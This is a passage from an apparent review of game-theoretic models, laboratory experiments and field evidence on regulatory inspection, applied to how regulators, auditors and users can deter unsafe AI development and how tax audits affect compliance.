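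When everyone knows the regulator's capacity, increasing it temporarily can be enough to escape the trap. If the regulator has the staff to punish four firms, the expected fine is 1.2 even if all ten violate, so they all comply. The regulator can then go back to two, because a firm that violated alone would still face certain punishment. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) calls this shift "tipping" and argues that it can reduce total punishment. In the example, the regulator punishes two firms every period in the bad equilibrium and none in the good one.

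A higher fine would also work, because any fine above 5 makes violating unprofitable even when all ten firms do it. In the second section, a higher fine changed nothing because the regulator responded by inspecting less. Here the regulator's limited staff determines how much it punishes, so a higher fine doesn't lead it to inspect less.

### Concentrating enforcement

The regulator can also escape the trap without adding staff. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a short essay by Kleiman, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, so both do. The authorities then announce that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al complies, so Bob would certainly be punished if he violated, and he complies too.

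The same method works for the ten firms. The regulator publishes a ranked list of the firms and promises to punish the two violators nearest the top. The first two firms would certainly be punished if they violated, whatever the others did, so they comply. The third firm can infer this and knows it would be among the top two violators, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each firm down to the tenth.

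Firms may not trust each other to reason this way, so Kleiman's earlier report recommends working in stages. The regulator first concentrates on a small group until its members comply, then uses the freed capacity to add more firms. It also has to tell firms about the threat directly, since they may not notice a change in the odds.

The order of the list matters. Suppose two of the ten firms gain 5 from violating, so that a fine of 3 never deters them. If they are at the top, they use up the regulator's capacity in every period, and the other eight can violate without being punished. If they are at the bottom, the regulator can still deter the eight above them, and because those eight comply, it has capacity left to punish the two.

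*Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) found a similar pattern in enforcement of the US Clean Water Act. An additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators instead of frequent ones. This was because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat against infrequent violators, so maintaining it took few resources, and not because those firms were more sensitive to it. The finding conflicts with the usual practice of treating frequent violators more harshly, and with the objection that targeting infrequent violators lets the worst firms off lightly.

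Lemos and Stein (2010) propose ranking violations by seriousness instead. If the regulator punishes only the worst ones, each violator wants to be slightly less bad than the rest, and as they all reduce their violations, the worst remaining one becomes milder. This also avoids a list of names, which would alarm developers that already fear officials will single them out. But the regulator needs a method of comparing violations that is acceptable to firms, which is difficult to find if the rules cover things as different as cybersecurity and biological risk.

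Concentrated enforcement is easier if it starts early. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, conclude that when illegal activity becomes more profitable, resources spent before the market has grown achieve more than the same resources spent later. In the ten-firm example, the regulator can punish every violator when there are only two. Once seven firms violate, it needs more staff, a higher fine or a list. It also helps to warn firms after a first violation and let them correct it, because a firm that then complies uses none of the regulator's capacity to punish.

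When every firm complies, the regulator's staff have nobody to punish, and a legislature looking for savings may cut them. If the remaining staff can punish only one firm, universal compliance is still an equilibrium, but it is more fragile. A firm then gains by violating once three other firms do, compared with six when there were enough staff to punish two.

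## Simulated populations of AI developers, users and auditors

The ranked list in the last section works only if the tenth firm can predict what the other nine will do. Many companies probably decide more simply, by watching what others get away with. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of behaviour. More successful strategies spread because other players copy them, and nobody has to be fully rational.

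In a typical simulation, a player occasionally compares its payoff with that of a random member of its own group. If the other player earns D more, the chance of copying its strategy is 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where β measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. When β is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more 52.5% of the time, and someone who earns 1 less 47.5% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, this small difference is usually enough for the better strategy to take over. Players also sometimes switch strategies at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

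Imitation tends to make inspections and violations rise and fall in cycles. When most firms comply, inspectors find few violations and inspect less. Violators then do better than compliant firms, which start to copy them, and violations rise until inspecting is worthwhile again.

An inspector that looks ahead can do better. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted would-be offenders who are not fully rational. The inspector does as well as if it could commit to an inspection rate. In the second section, commitment was hard because the firm could foresee that the regulator would break its promise. Firms that only imitate others respond to how violators have fared, so the inspector doesn't need them to believe a promise. It keeps inspecting because it can foresee that violations would spread if it stopped.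 The model fits an industry of many small firms better than a handful of AI developers, who can also think ahead.

### Users who check developers

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to AI. In its model, users do the checking, and the regulator appears only as a fixed penalty for unsafe systems. Trust means checking less, so a user who trusts a developer spends less on finding out what its system does.

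Each user deals with one developer for several rounds, and the developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. Suppose there are 10 rounds. A developer earns 4 in each round that the user adopts its system. Being safe lowers its payoff by 1, and the penalty for an unsafe system in use is 0.5. A user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and a check lowers the user's payoff by 0.2. The table shows average payoffs per round for the five user strategies.

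| User strategy | User, with a safe developer | User, with an unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Check every round, adopt if the last round was safe | 3.8 | −0.28 | 3 | 0.35 |
| The same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.9 | −0.28 | 3 | 0.35 |
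| The same, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 3.8 | −0.18 | 3 | 0.35 |

These numbers, like nearly every payoff in this section, are assumptions and don't come from data on any real developer. The models can show which comparisons matter, such as whether the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, but not how often real developers cut corners.

A safe developer earns 3 per round whether or not users check. An unsafe one earns 3.5 per round with users who never check, but with users who check it earns 3.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, or 0.35 on average. Checking lowers the unsafe developer's payoff because those users leave. The penalty doesn't cause the drop, because it falls on any unsafe system in use, whether or not the user checked.

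Only some users have to check. If a share k of users check and the rest always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 − 3.15k on average, which is less than 3 once k is above about 16%.

But when all developers are safe, the checks find nothing. A user who never checks earns 4, slightly more than any user who does, so other users copy those who don't check. Once fewer than 16% of users are checking, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones and start to spread. Checking becomes worthwhile again only after enough developers have turned unsafe. The next table shows how many must be unsafe, with the other user payoffs unchanged.

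| Cost of one check | Share of unsafe developers at which checking starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 80% |

Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with a safety cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, which leave these shares unchanged. When the checking cost was low, developers quickly became safe and stayed that way. At a checking cost of 0.5, safe development repeatedly rose and collapsed. At a checking cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then permanently abandoned the technology.

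This is the one-period inspection game again, with users as the inspectors, and Tsebelis's paradox returns with it. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 only reduces the share of users who need to check, from 16% to 4%. The paradox ends when the penalty exceeds 1, the cost of safety, because safe developers then earn more even if nobody checks. (The paper's list of equilibria leaves out the mixed one that these cycles turn around, apparently through a slip in the algebra, but it follows from the paper's payoffs.)

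A more serious limitation is that developers in the model can't change during the relationship, so a user who has seen one safe round could stop checking that developer without any risk. Real developers release new versions, and one with a good record might start cutting corners. With the payoffs above, a user would deter this until the last round if they kept checking a quarter of the time, but not if they stopped checking.

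### Three long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues found three stable outcomes besides the cycles. Which ones are possible depends on the penalty and on whether users are still better off with an unsafe system than with none.

| | Unsafe AI still benefits users | Unsafe AI harms users |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty below the cost of safety | Unsafe AI that everyone adopts | Unsafe AI that nobody adopts |
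| Penalty above the cost of safety | Safe AI that everyone adopts | Either safe AI that everyone adopts or unsafe AI that nobody adopts |

When unsafe AI harms users, mutual distrust can last no matter how high the penalty is, because developers without users never pay it. A developer that nobody trusts would pay for safety without gaining users, and a user who tried a system would find it unsafe.

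The cost of checking, which isn't in this table, affects which outcome a population reaches and how long that takes. In simulations with 100 users and 100 developers, adoption was higher when users could adjust their checking to a developer's record. Strategies that did this were most common when a check cost less than about 0.2.

Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which each player learns by trial and error from its own payoffs. Safe development now survived a checking cost of 1 but collapsed at a cost of 2. When players tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, however, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost. Faster learning made development less safe because users gave up checking sooner. A market may therefore be safer if a few users, such as journalists and academic researchers, keep checking when it no longer seems worthwhile.

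### When cheaper checks help

Cheap checking helps in this model, whereas Achim and Knoepfle, discussed in the last section, found a case where cheaper inspections remove a firm's incentive to work. The two results rest on different assumptions about what a compliant firm gains when it isn't checked. A safe developer in the user model earns 3 per round whether or not anyone checks, so frequent checks don't reduce its payoff. Achim and Knoepfle's firm can change its effort at any time, and cheaper inspections shorten the period when it can slack off unnoticed.

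The models also differ in how soon effort takes effect. A developer that pays for safety is safe at once, whereas Achim and Knoepfle's firm has to wait until the next shock for its effort to matter. Because of that delay, approval had to be worth at least 1.2 times the cost of effort in their example, and cheaper inspections did harm only when approval was worth less than that. In the user example, adoption is worth four times the cost of safety.

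Both models therefore support cheap checks when approval is worth much more to a developer than compliance costs, which is probably true of the largest AI companies. Cheap checks could backfire when compliance is barely worthwhile for the developer, as with a small company whose safety work costs nearly as much as its product earns.

### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

A fixed penalty requires someone to impose it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) added regulators as a third population with interests of their own. In this model, users who trust a system simply adopt it. A regulator receives funding when users adopt AI, and it pays extra to enforce the rules and to punish a violator.

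Suppose the funding is 4, enforcement costs 0.5 and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. If users can't tell which regulators enforce the rules, a regulator gets the same funding whether or not it does, so enforcement only adds costs. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and the size of the fine doesn't matter because nobody imposes it.

In the first of two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues tested, the government rewards a regulator for catching unsafe developers. If the reward is 3 and everyone adopts AI, the regulator gains 2.5 for each unsafe developer it catches, after the cost of punishment, so enforcement breaks even when 20% of developers are unsafe. Below that share, regulators stop enforcing, so the reward can't sustain full compliance.

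In the second, users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only under a regulator that enforces. Enforcement then costs 0.5 and brings in funding of 4, even if every developer is safe. This gives the regulator a reason to carry out inspections that find nothing, which is the difficult part of commitment, as the second section showed. The remedy fails if enforcement costs more than the funding it brings in. It also doesn't end distrust once every regulator has stopped enforcing, because users who insist on enforcement then don't adopt AI and earn 0, the same as users who never adopt.

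The reputations must also be accurate and public, and regulators must lose money when users leave. A private auditor that depends on its reputation might meet these conditions, but a government agency whose budget the legislature sets does not, unless voters or legislators punish it for lax enforcement.

### Paying auditors for vigilance

Governments could also delegate some of the work to private bodies and decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposed "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. These regulators work much like third-party auditors but may also have powers such as imposing fines.

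In the model, good evaluation tools cost an auditor 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. An auditor without them catches none. The companies see whether the auditor has the tools before they decide how to behave. Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay an auditor 1.2. A bounty goes to the auditor only for catching an unsafe company. Vigilance pay goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows what the auditor earns.

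| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, with tools | Bounty, without tools | Vigilance pay, with tools | Vigilance pay, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor has the tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of 1.2 is too small to pay for the tools even if every company is unsafe, though a bounty above 1.67 would be enough in that case. In the last row, no bounty is enough, because companies behave well once they see that the auditor has the tools, so the auditor catches nobody and collects no bounty. In the second section's example, a reward for catching violations did sustain some inspection, because the firm couldn't see whether an inspector was coming.

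Vigilance pay rewards the auditor for deterring violations, so buying the tools is worthwhile in the last row. But in the first row, where companies are safe out of habit, an auditor can save money by giving up its tools, and unsafe companies can then return. In the simulations this happened often enough that some auditors always lacked the tools. A larger payment helps, and above about 2.8 the tools pay for themselves even if all companies are unsafe. But auditors would then also buy the tools where the risks are low, and slow down companies that society would prefer to let move fast.

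The scheme also needs a government that discovers the violations auditors miss, as it always does in the model. With a payment of 1.2, it must discover more than 83% of them, or an auditor without tools will earn more in the last row. With a payment of 3, one in three is enough. A government with weak monitoring of its own would therefore have to pay auditors more and accept some unnecessary caution. The field evidence on hired auditors bears on whether they respond to pay in this way.

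### An auditor that checks data deletion

*Governing AI Forgetting*, by Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), models one auditor and one company instead of large populations. Privacy laws in the EU and China let people demand that a company delete their data. A model trained on the data still contains traces of it, and removing them makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave some in.

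An auditor can't verify deletion with certainty, but it can run statistical tests. It detects a violation with probability 1 − e^(−mε), where m is the number of tests and ε measures how incomplete the deletion is. The auditor chooses m and the company chooses ε, each without seeing the other's choice. The table applies the paper's equations to a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test.

| Share of training data to be deleted | Incompleteness of deletion (ε) | Tests | Chance of detection |
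|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

As requests grow, the company deletes less thoroughly to protect its model. The auditor at first runs more tests, but once requests pass about 4.6% it runs fewer, because careless deletion is easier to detect. Lin and colleagues present this as a paradox, but in the example the number of tests falls only from 7.4 to 7.1. They also note that China has reduced the required frequency of audits while several EU countries have increased theirs, which fits their model if Chinese companies face more requests and higher fines. This is weak support because the high volume of requests in China is expected rather than measured.

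Higher fines improve deletion in this model, where the auditor counts the fine as a gain, as in the tax model from the second section. Raising the fine beyond about twice the cost of a test has little further effect.

Lin and colleagues also let the auditor announce the number of tests in advance. This always raises the auditor's payoff, which combines income from fines, the cost of testing and some concern for privacy, but it doesn't always improve compliance. Their simulations weight the auditor's finances so heavily that it does best by announcing fewer tests. The company then deletes less thoroughly, and the auditor saves more on tests than it loses in fines. Both gain at the expense of the people whose data should have been deleted. The agency in the second section that ignored the harm of violations also did best by announcing a low inspection rate. Publishing an inspection plan is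 therefore a good sign only if the regulator cares more about compliance than about its budget.

Only the loss of accuracy in this model is based on measurement. It comes from a very small classifier, with 7,850 parameters, that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Deletion could affect a large language model's accuracy quite differently.

### Language models in the three roles

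The simulated players described so far follow simple rules for copying or learning. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) instead gave the roles of user, developer and regulator to language models. They described the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' model in a prompt and had either GPT-4o or Mistral Large play all three roles. Some games lasted one round and others ten.

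They concluded that the language models tended to be more pessimistic than game theory predicts, with less trust and less compliance, but the individual results are more mixed.

| Game | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| One round, regulators' reputations hidden | Users mostly stay away, and developers are divided | Much like GPT-4o if enforcement is cheap, but trusting and compliant if it is expensive |
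| One round, reputations visible | More trust and compliance | Users stay away, developers are unsafe and regulators don't enforce |
| Ten rounds | Developers and regulators start out cooperative and become less so, while users' trust stays low | Trust and cooperation dip, then recover |

The theory recommends letting users see regulators' reputations. Doing so helped with GPT-4o but did harm with Mistral Large when the game lasted one round. When reputations are hidden, the theory usually predicts that users adopt unsafe AI while regulators do nothing. With GPT-4o, the simulated users were more cautious than predicted, and the simulated regulators enforced more often.

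Buscemi and colleagues also gave the players personalities, such as a strict regulator or a risk-averse user. Most of these games ended with no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement, but they lasted only one round each and had visible reputations and low enforcement costs.

The pessimism might reflect public mistrust of regulators in the models' training text, as the paper suggests, but the experiments didn't test this. They also don't provide independent support for the theory, since the study reuses its payoffs and shares several authors with the three papers on users and regulators above. Both language models are old by late-2026 standards. We can infer little from the results about how officials or executives would act, but they matter for any agency considering asking an AI model how strictly to enforce its rules, because two models given the same payoffs could recommend opposite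 policies.

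## Laboratory experiments on inspection and trust

The language models in the last section responded to the same payoffs in conflicting ways. People in laboratory experiments also depart from the theory, but some of their departures are predictable. In most of the experiments below, students at computers choose whether to obey a rule and earn money that depends on their choices.

### Leniency as a reward

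Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme of lenient and strict inspection groups on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student chose 61 times whether to comply or violate and earned between $6.75 and $15.25. The students played seven series of periods with different compliance costs and different chances of returning to the lenient group after passing an inspection. After each period, the series had a 90% chance of continuing, which gives the future the same weight as a discount factor of 0.9.

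In the key treatment, complying cost 200 and the chance of return was 0.9, so the most profitable plan, as shown earlier, was to comply only in the strict group. The students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one. An earlier experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller found 12% and 75% in a similar treatment. Their subjects chose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of "comply" and "violate", so the moral wording probably made little difference.

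Overall, the students complied in about 30% of their choices, close to the 31% the theory predicts. The match is partly luck, because they complied more often than predicted in the lenient group and less often in the strict one, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

Cason and Gangadharan explain the errors as noisy choice. In their model, the chance of choosing a plan rises smoothly with its payoff, much as in the formula for imitation in the last section, so people make mistakes that lose them a little more often than mistakes that lose them a lot. The table applies this idea to single choices in the strict group. It shows how much a student lost on average from one wrong choice, calculated from the experiment's payoffs.

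| Cost of complying | Chance of return | More profitable choice | Cost of a wrong choice | Share of choices that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | Comply | 6.9 cents | 18% |
| 100 | 0.1 | Comply | 4.2 cents | 22% |
| 200 | 0.9 | Comply | 4.2 cents | 37% |
| 200 | 0.1 | Violate | 1.8 cents | 51% |
| 375 | 0.9 | Violate | 1.5 cents | 36% |
| 375 | 0.1 | Violate | 13.5 cents | 19% |

Errors were most common when they cost less than 2 cents, but even at 13.5 cents almost one choice in five was wrong. Cason and Gangadharan also tested whether fear of risk could explain the pattern and found no evidence that it did. A core of honest students could not explain the results either, since every student violated at least a third of the time.

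This is a warning about the version of Harrington's scheme that uses the fewest inspections, which makes compliance only barely worthwhile in the strict group. People like these students would then violate about half the time. But the scheme also had some effect where the theory predicts none. When complying cost 375, violating was always more profitable, yet students in the strict group complied 36% of the time if they had a good chance of leaving it and 19% if they didn't.

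A regulator that catches a violation can also audit the firm's earlier conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 experiment by Alm and colleagues in which the authority, after catching a cheat, audited either that person's earlier tax returns or their next ones. Auditing the next returns produced less compliance, because people could cheat until they were caught and then comply for two periods, whereas they couldn't change returns they had already filed. Auditing past conduct works only if records of it survive, as they do for taxes but often not for pollution.

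### Higher fines

Tsebelis argued that higher fines reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 people in Leipzig. Half could steal from another participant, which gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. The rest were inspectors, who could pay 5 points to check one person and received 10 for catching a thief. The fine was 6 points for fifteen periods and 25 for another fifteen, with the high fine first in some sessions. New groups formed every period, so nobody could build a reputation.

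In equilibrium, people would steal half the time under either fine, while inspectors would check 83% of the time when the fine is low and 20% when it is high. In the experiment, the higher fine cut the odds of a theft by about two-thirds. It also reduced inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but by less than in equilibrium. At the higher fine of 25, stealing pays only if inspectors check less than 20% of the time. They checked more often than that, so participants had good reason to steal less.

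Inspectors may need more than fifteen periods to adjust fully. But an agency that reassigns its staff once a year would need fifteen years to make as many adjustments, so even a temporary effect could be useful.

In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) changed the inspectors' reward instead, in an experiment with 200 people. The theory predicts less theft and no change in inspections. Theft fell, which supports Tsebelis's advice to change the monitors' payoffs, but inspections also rose. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives more than the theory predicts.

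A higher fine might also deter people by making them expect more inspections. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied this online with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take about €9 meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the fine but not the chance of detection. When another participant had chosen the fine, enforcers paid for more detection at higher fines. As a group, the potential takers didn't expect this. About a third thought higher fines went with more detection, and another third thought the opposite.

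They still took the money less often when the fine was higher. In one of the paper's regressions, the estimated chance that a participant who expected little detection would take the money fell from about 74% at the lowest of four fines to 32% at the third, with no further drop at the highest. But the enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone, so their choices provide little evidence about how an inspector who weighs costs against rewards would behave. The result about beliefs is more useful, because it implies that a legislature can't count on higher fines to make firms expect more visits, so the regulator has to tell them separately.

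### Fines and bonuses in a long relationship

Regulators and firms usually know each other, unlike the strangers in these penalty experiments. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) kept 89 pairs of people together for at least 70 rounds at the University of Nottingham. In each pair, one person played an employer and the other an employee, who chose whether to work or shirk. Work cost the employee 15 points and earned the employer 40. The employee's wage was 20 points, which the employer could withhold only if an inspection, costing the employer 15, caught the employee shirking.

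In the equilibrium of the one-round game, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. Employees in the experiment shirked only 46% of the time, so a shared history seems to have helped. But the pairs fell well short of the nearly full cooperation that the theory of repeated games also allows. Shirking stayed roughly constant over the 70 rounds while employers inspected more often as time went on, so the relationship didn't build trust.

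In four other treatments, employers could also fine employees or pay them bonuses at the end of a round. An employer could spend up to 5 points, and each point spent took 3 points from the employee or gave the employee 3. In two of these treatments, the employer had to inspect first.

| Treatment | Inspections | Shirking | Joint earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra fines or bonuses | 70% | 46% | 42.9 |
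| Fines, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% | 47.5 |
| Bonuses, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% | 48.7 |
| Fines at any time | 55% | 29% | 46.8 |
| Bonuses at any time | 32% | 15% | 62.5 |

Allowing bonuses at any time worked best, but a regulator could rarely do the same. The employers could tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, whereas a regulator usually has to inspect to find out. Part of the rise in joint earnings is automatic, because each point spent on a bonus creates 3 points.

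The treatments that required an inspection are closer to regulation, and in them fines and bonuses reduced shirking equally. The employer took all the extra earnings under fines, but bonuses also raised the employee's earnings, from 20.1 to 23.4. A firm would therefore have more reason to support a system of rewards, such as the flexible treatment that Scholz proposed.

Fines seem to have deterred shirking mainly as a threat. When employers could fine only after an inspection, employees they caught shirking did it again in the next round 48% of the time after the largest fine and 50% of the time after no fine. Bonuses had an effect only when employers paid them. When employers could give bonuses at any time, employees who had worked without being inspected shirked in the next round 2% of the time after the largest bonus and 32% of the time after no bonus.

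Employers occasionally fined someone who had worked. When they did so without an inspection, each point they spent on the fine raised the chance of shirking in the next round by about 11 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain because employers fined someone who had worked only 36 times, with or without an inspection. Still, the result suggests that a false positive can do damage immediately, before anyone has calculated how it changes the long-run value of a good record.

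Nosenzo and colleagues then recruited 72 more people and let employers both pay bonuses and impose fines. When employers could do so at any time, they paid bonuses in 71% of rounds and imposed fines in 5%, and shirking fell to 11%.

### Trust and power

Psychologists have studied trust more directly by changing what people believe about a tax authority. Erich Kirchler and colleagues' "slippery slope" framework holds that people pay taxes either because they trust the authority or because it has the power to catch them. In this framework, trust leads people to comply willingly, power leads them to comply grudgingly, and people evade taxes when both are low.

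Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler (2010), in *Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance*, asked 120 students to imagine living in a country called Varosia and to pay taxes there for twenty periods. The students read different descriptions of its authorities, which varied in whether they were trustworthy or corrupt and whether they were good at catching evaders. In fact, every student faced the same 10% chance of an audit and a fine equal to the unpaid tax. Evading one unit of tax therefore gained a student 0.8 units on average, so one who cared only about money would have paid nothing. The table shows how much of the tax due they paid.

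| | Weak authority | Powerful authority |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy authority | 47% | 57% |
| Trustworthy authority | 51% | 74% |

Only the 74% figure differed clearly from the rest. Trust may therefore have most of its effect when people also think the authority can catch cheats, although the experiment was too small to establish this.

Wahl and colleagues then gave the same descriptions to 127 self-employed taxpayers, who said how they would behave but received no money. They intended to pay more tax when the authority was powerful, whether or not they trusted it. They also rated how likely they would be to cheat when detection was very unlikely, for example by claiming a dinner with friends as a business expense. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.7 when they distrusted a powerful authority and 3.6 when they trusted it. A powerful regulator may therefore get developers to comply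 where it can check, but distrust may still lead to more cheating where it can't. This is a serious problem in AI because outsiders see little of what developers do internally.

Later studies repeated the method with many more participants. Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2022) confirmed the framework's assumptions among 2,786 self-employed taxpayers in eleven countries, and *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* had 14,509 participants. These studies also used imaginary scenarios. Someone who has just read that an authority is corrupt can guess which answer the researchers expect, and a larger sample doesn't solve this problem.

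Dimitras, Fourlas and Kirchler (2025) surveyed 1,761 owners of very small businesses in Greece about the country's tax authority. Owners who trusted it reported more voluntary compliance, while those who saw it as coercive reported more enforced compliance. The survey can't show that trust caused the compliance, since honest owners may trust the authority because it has never given them trouble.

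### Starting from suspicion

Most of these studies describe an authority once and measure the response. In *Building versus maintaining a perceived confidence-based tax climate*, Gangl, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) described an existing climate of trust or distrust, then a change in the authority. They told 199 adults online and 263 students in a laboratory that taxpayers and officials in an imaginary country either trusted or distrusted each other. Participants then read that a new government had changed how the tax authority worked. In one version, the authority now audited often and punished severely, but followed the law, explained its decisions and employed competent staff. Participants rated the climate of trust from 1 to 7 before and after the change.

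| Starting point | Participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Online | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Distrust | Students | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Trust | Online | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Trust | Students | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Gangl and colleagues conclude that strict but fair enforcement builds trust where it was low and erodes it where it was high. However, all four ratings end close to 4, so participants may have judged the new authority without regard to the old one. Strictness itself did seem to reduce trust somewhat. When a fair authority used few audits and low penalties, ratings from participants who began with trust stayed almost unchanged, at 5.7 online and 5.2 among students.

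Strict enforcement raised tax payments among the students, who earned real money, from 68% to 74% of the tax due. The increase didn't clearly differ between students who started from trust and those who started from distrust. Among online participants, strict enforcement had no clear effect on payments. Enforcement can therefore reduce trust without reducing compliance, at least over the five simulated years that followed the change.

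Each rating in the table comes from only 23 to 35 people. Still, the results suggest that a regulator that firms already distrust can inspect them often without making the distrust worse, if the firms can see that the inspectors are competent and follow the rules.

### Just after an audit

In many tax experiments, people pay less immediately after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb won't land in the same crater. Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, discuss two possible causes. People may wrongly think that a random audit is less likely just after they have had one, or they may evade tax to win back what the audit cost them. Kastlunger and colleagues (2009), in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, had people file taxes 60 times and concluded that misjudging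 the odds was the main cause.

*Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?* (Kasper and Alm, 2021) found no strong overall drop in compliance after an audit. But people whose audit showed that they had reported everything correctly were substantially less compliant the next time.

Kasper and Rablen (2022), in *Tax Compliance After An Audit*, point to a statistical problem that could produce the same pattern. Nobody can report more than their full income. If a taxpayer sometimes reports 100% and sometimes 80%, their average report after a fully honest year will be lower than 100% whether or not there was an audit. A fair test compares audited taxpayers with equally honest taxpayers who weren't audited.

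Misjudgment does seem to play a part. When audits were random, Kasper and Rablen's participants lowered their estimate of the risk of an audit after having one. But the effect of an audit also depended on what people could learn from it. If their reports influenced the chance of being audited, an audit could teach them that honest reporting made audits less likely. Inspecting firms according to their record might therefore prevent some of the lapse, as well as creating incentives. A review by Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) lists other things an audit can change, including how uncertain taxpayers are about what they owe.

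A firm that relaxes after an inspection may be right that another is unlikely soon, since the regulator may stay away for a while, as in Achim and Knoepfle's model. Reminding firms that they could be inspected again at any time will help only if it is true.

### From students to firms

All these experiments studied people who decided alone. Gangl and colleagues cite research showing that students in tax experiments behave much like real taxpayers, but a company decides through managers and lawyers, and a mistake can cost it millions. Noisy choice implies that such a company will make fewer errors than students risking a few cents. It would violate almost every time in Harrington's lenient group and might stop complying in the strict one as soon as compliance became slightly unprofitable. Its lawyers are also less likely than students to believe that one random audit lowers the chance of the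 next. For large firms, the theory may therefore predict these choices better than the laboratory averages do.

The experimental results on fines probably apply better outside the laboratory because they depend on inspectors being slow to adjust. An agency with a fixed budget and permanent staff may adjust even more slowly than a student who can choose again every minute.

None of the experiments included competition between firms. A student who complied lost a known number of points, but a company that delays a product to meet a safety rule may lose customers to a rival that ignores the rule. How much it expects to lose by complying therefore depends on whether it expects the rival to comply, so suspicion that others are cheating could reduce compliance even if every firm trusts the regulator.

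It is harder to say how far the findings on trust and unfair fines apply. Students could retaliate for a few cents, while a company that broke the law out of resentment would risk far more. But a company can express resentment legally and with little risk by doing only what the rules require. An auditor of an AI model relies partly on the developer's staff to point out problems the auditor didn't ask about, and a developer that feels unfairly treated can tell its staff to answer only what they are asked.

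## Field evidence from tax audits and government inspections

A tax authority usually audits the people it suspects. If they later pay less tax than their neighbours, the audit may have made them less compliant, or the authority may have picked people who were going to pay less anyway. Several countries avoid this problem by auditing some taxpayers at random. Those who could have been picked but weren't show what the audited taxpayers would have done without an audit.

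Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied a British programme that picked more than 53,000 taxpayers at random over eleven tax years. They matched each one with six others who could have been picked, and followed both groups for up to eight years. More than a third of the returns that auditors checked understated the tax owed. The average audit brought in about £830 directly and another £1,230 over the next five years, because people reported more. This effect peaked two years after the audited tax year, partly because many people had already filed their next return when they heard about the audit. It was close to zero by the eighth year.

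Random IRS audits had a similar effect in the United States. In a draft of *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that the audits raised reported taxable income by 2.7% on average. Reported wages rose by only 0.45%, since employers also report them to the IRS, which leaves people little to hide. Reported self-employment income rose by 7.5%, but the increase soon faded. In the published version (2018), audits also had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers, and people with volatile incomes soon went back to their old behaviour.

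### Fear, information or learning

Advani and colleagues used the speed at which the effect of audits fades to study why audits work. The effect on dividends and self-employment income was nearly gone three years after its peak, while the effect on pension income kept about 80% of its strength after six. This pattern doesn't fit two possible explanations. If audits taught people that penalties were harsher than they had thought, the effect should be permanent. If people expected the authority to watch them more closely for a while, the effect should fade equally fast for every kind of income.

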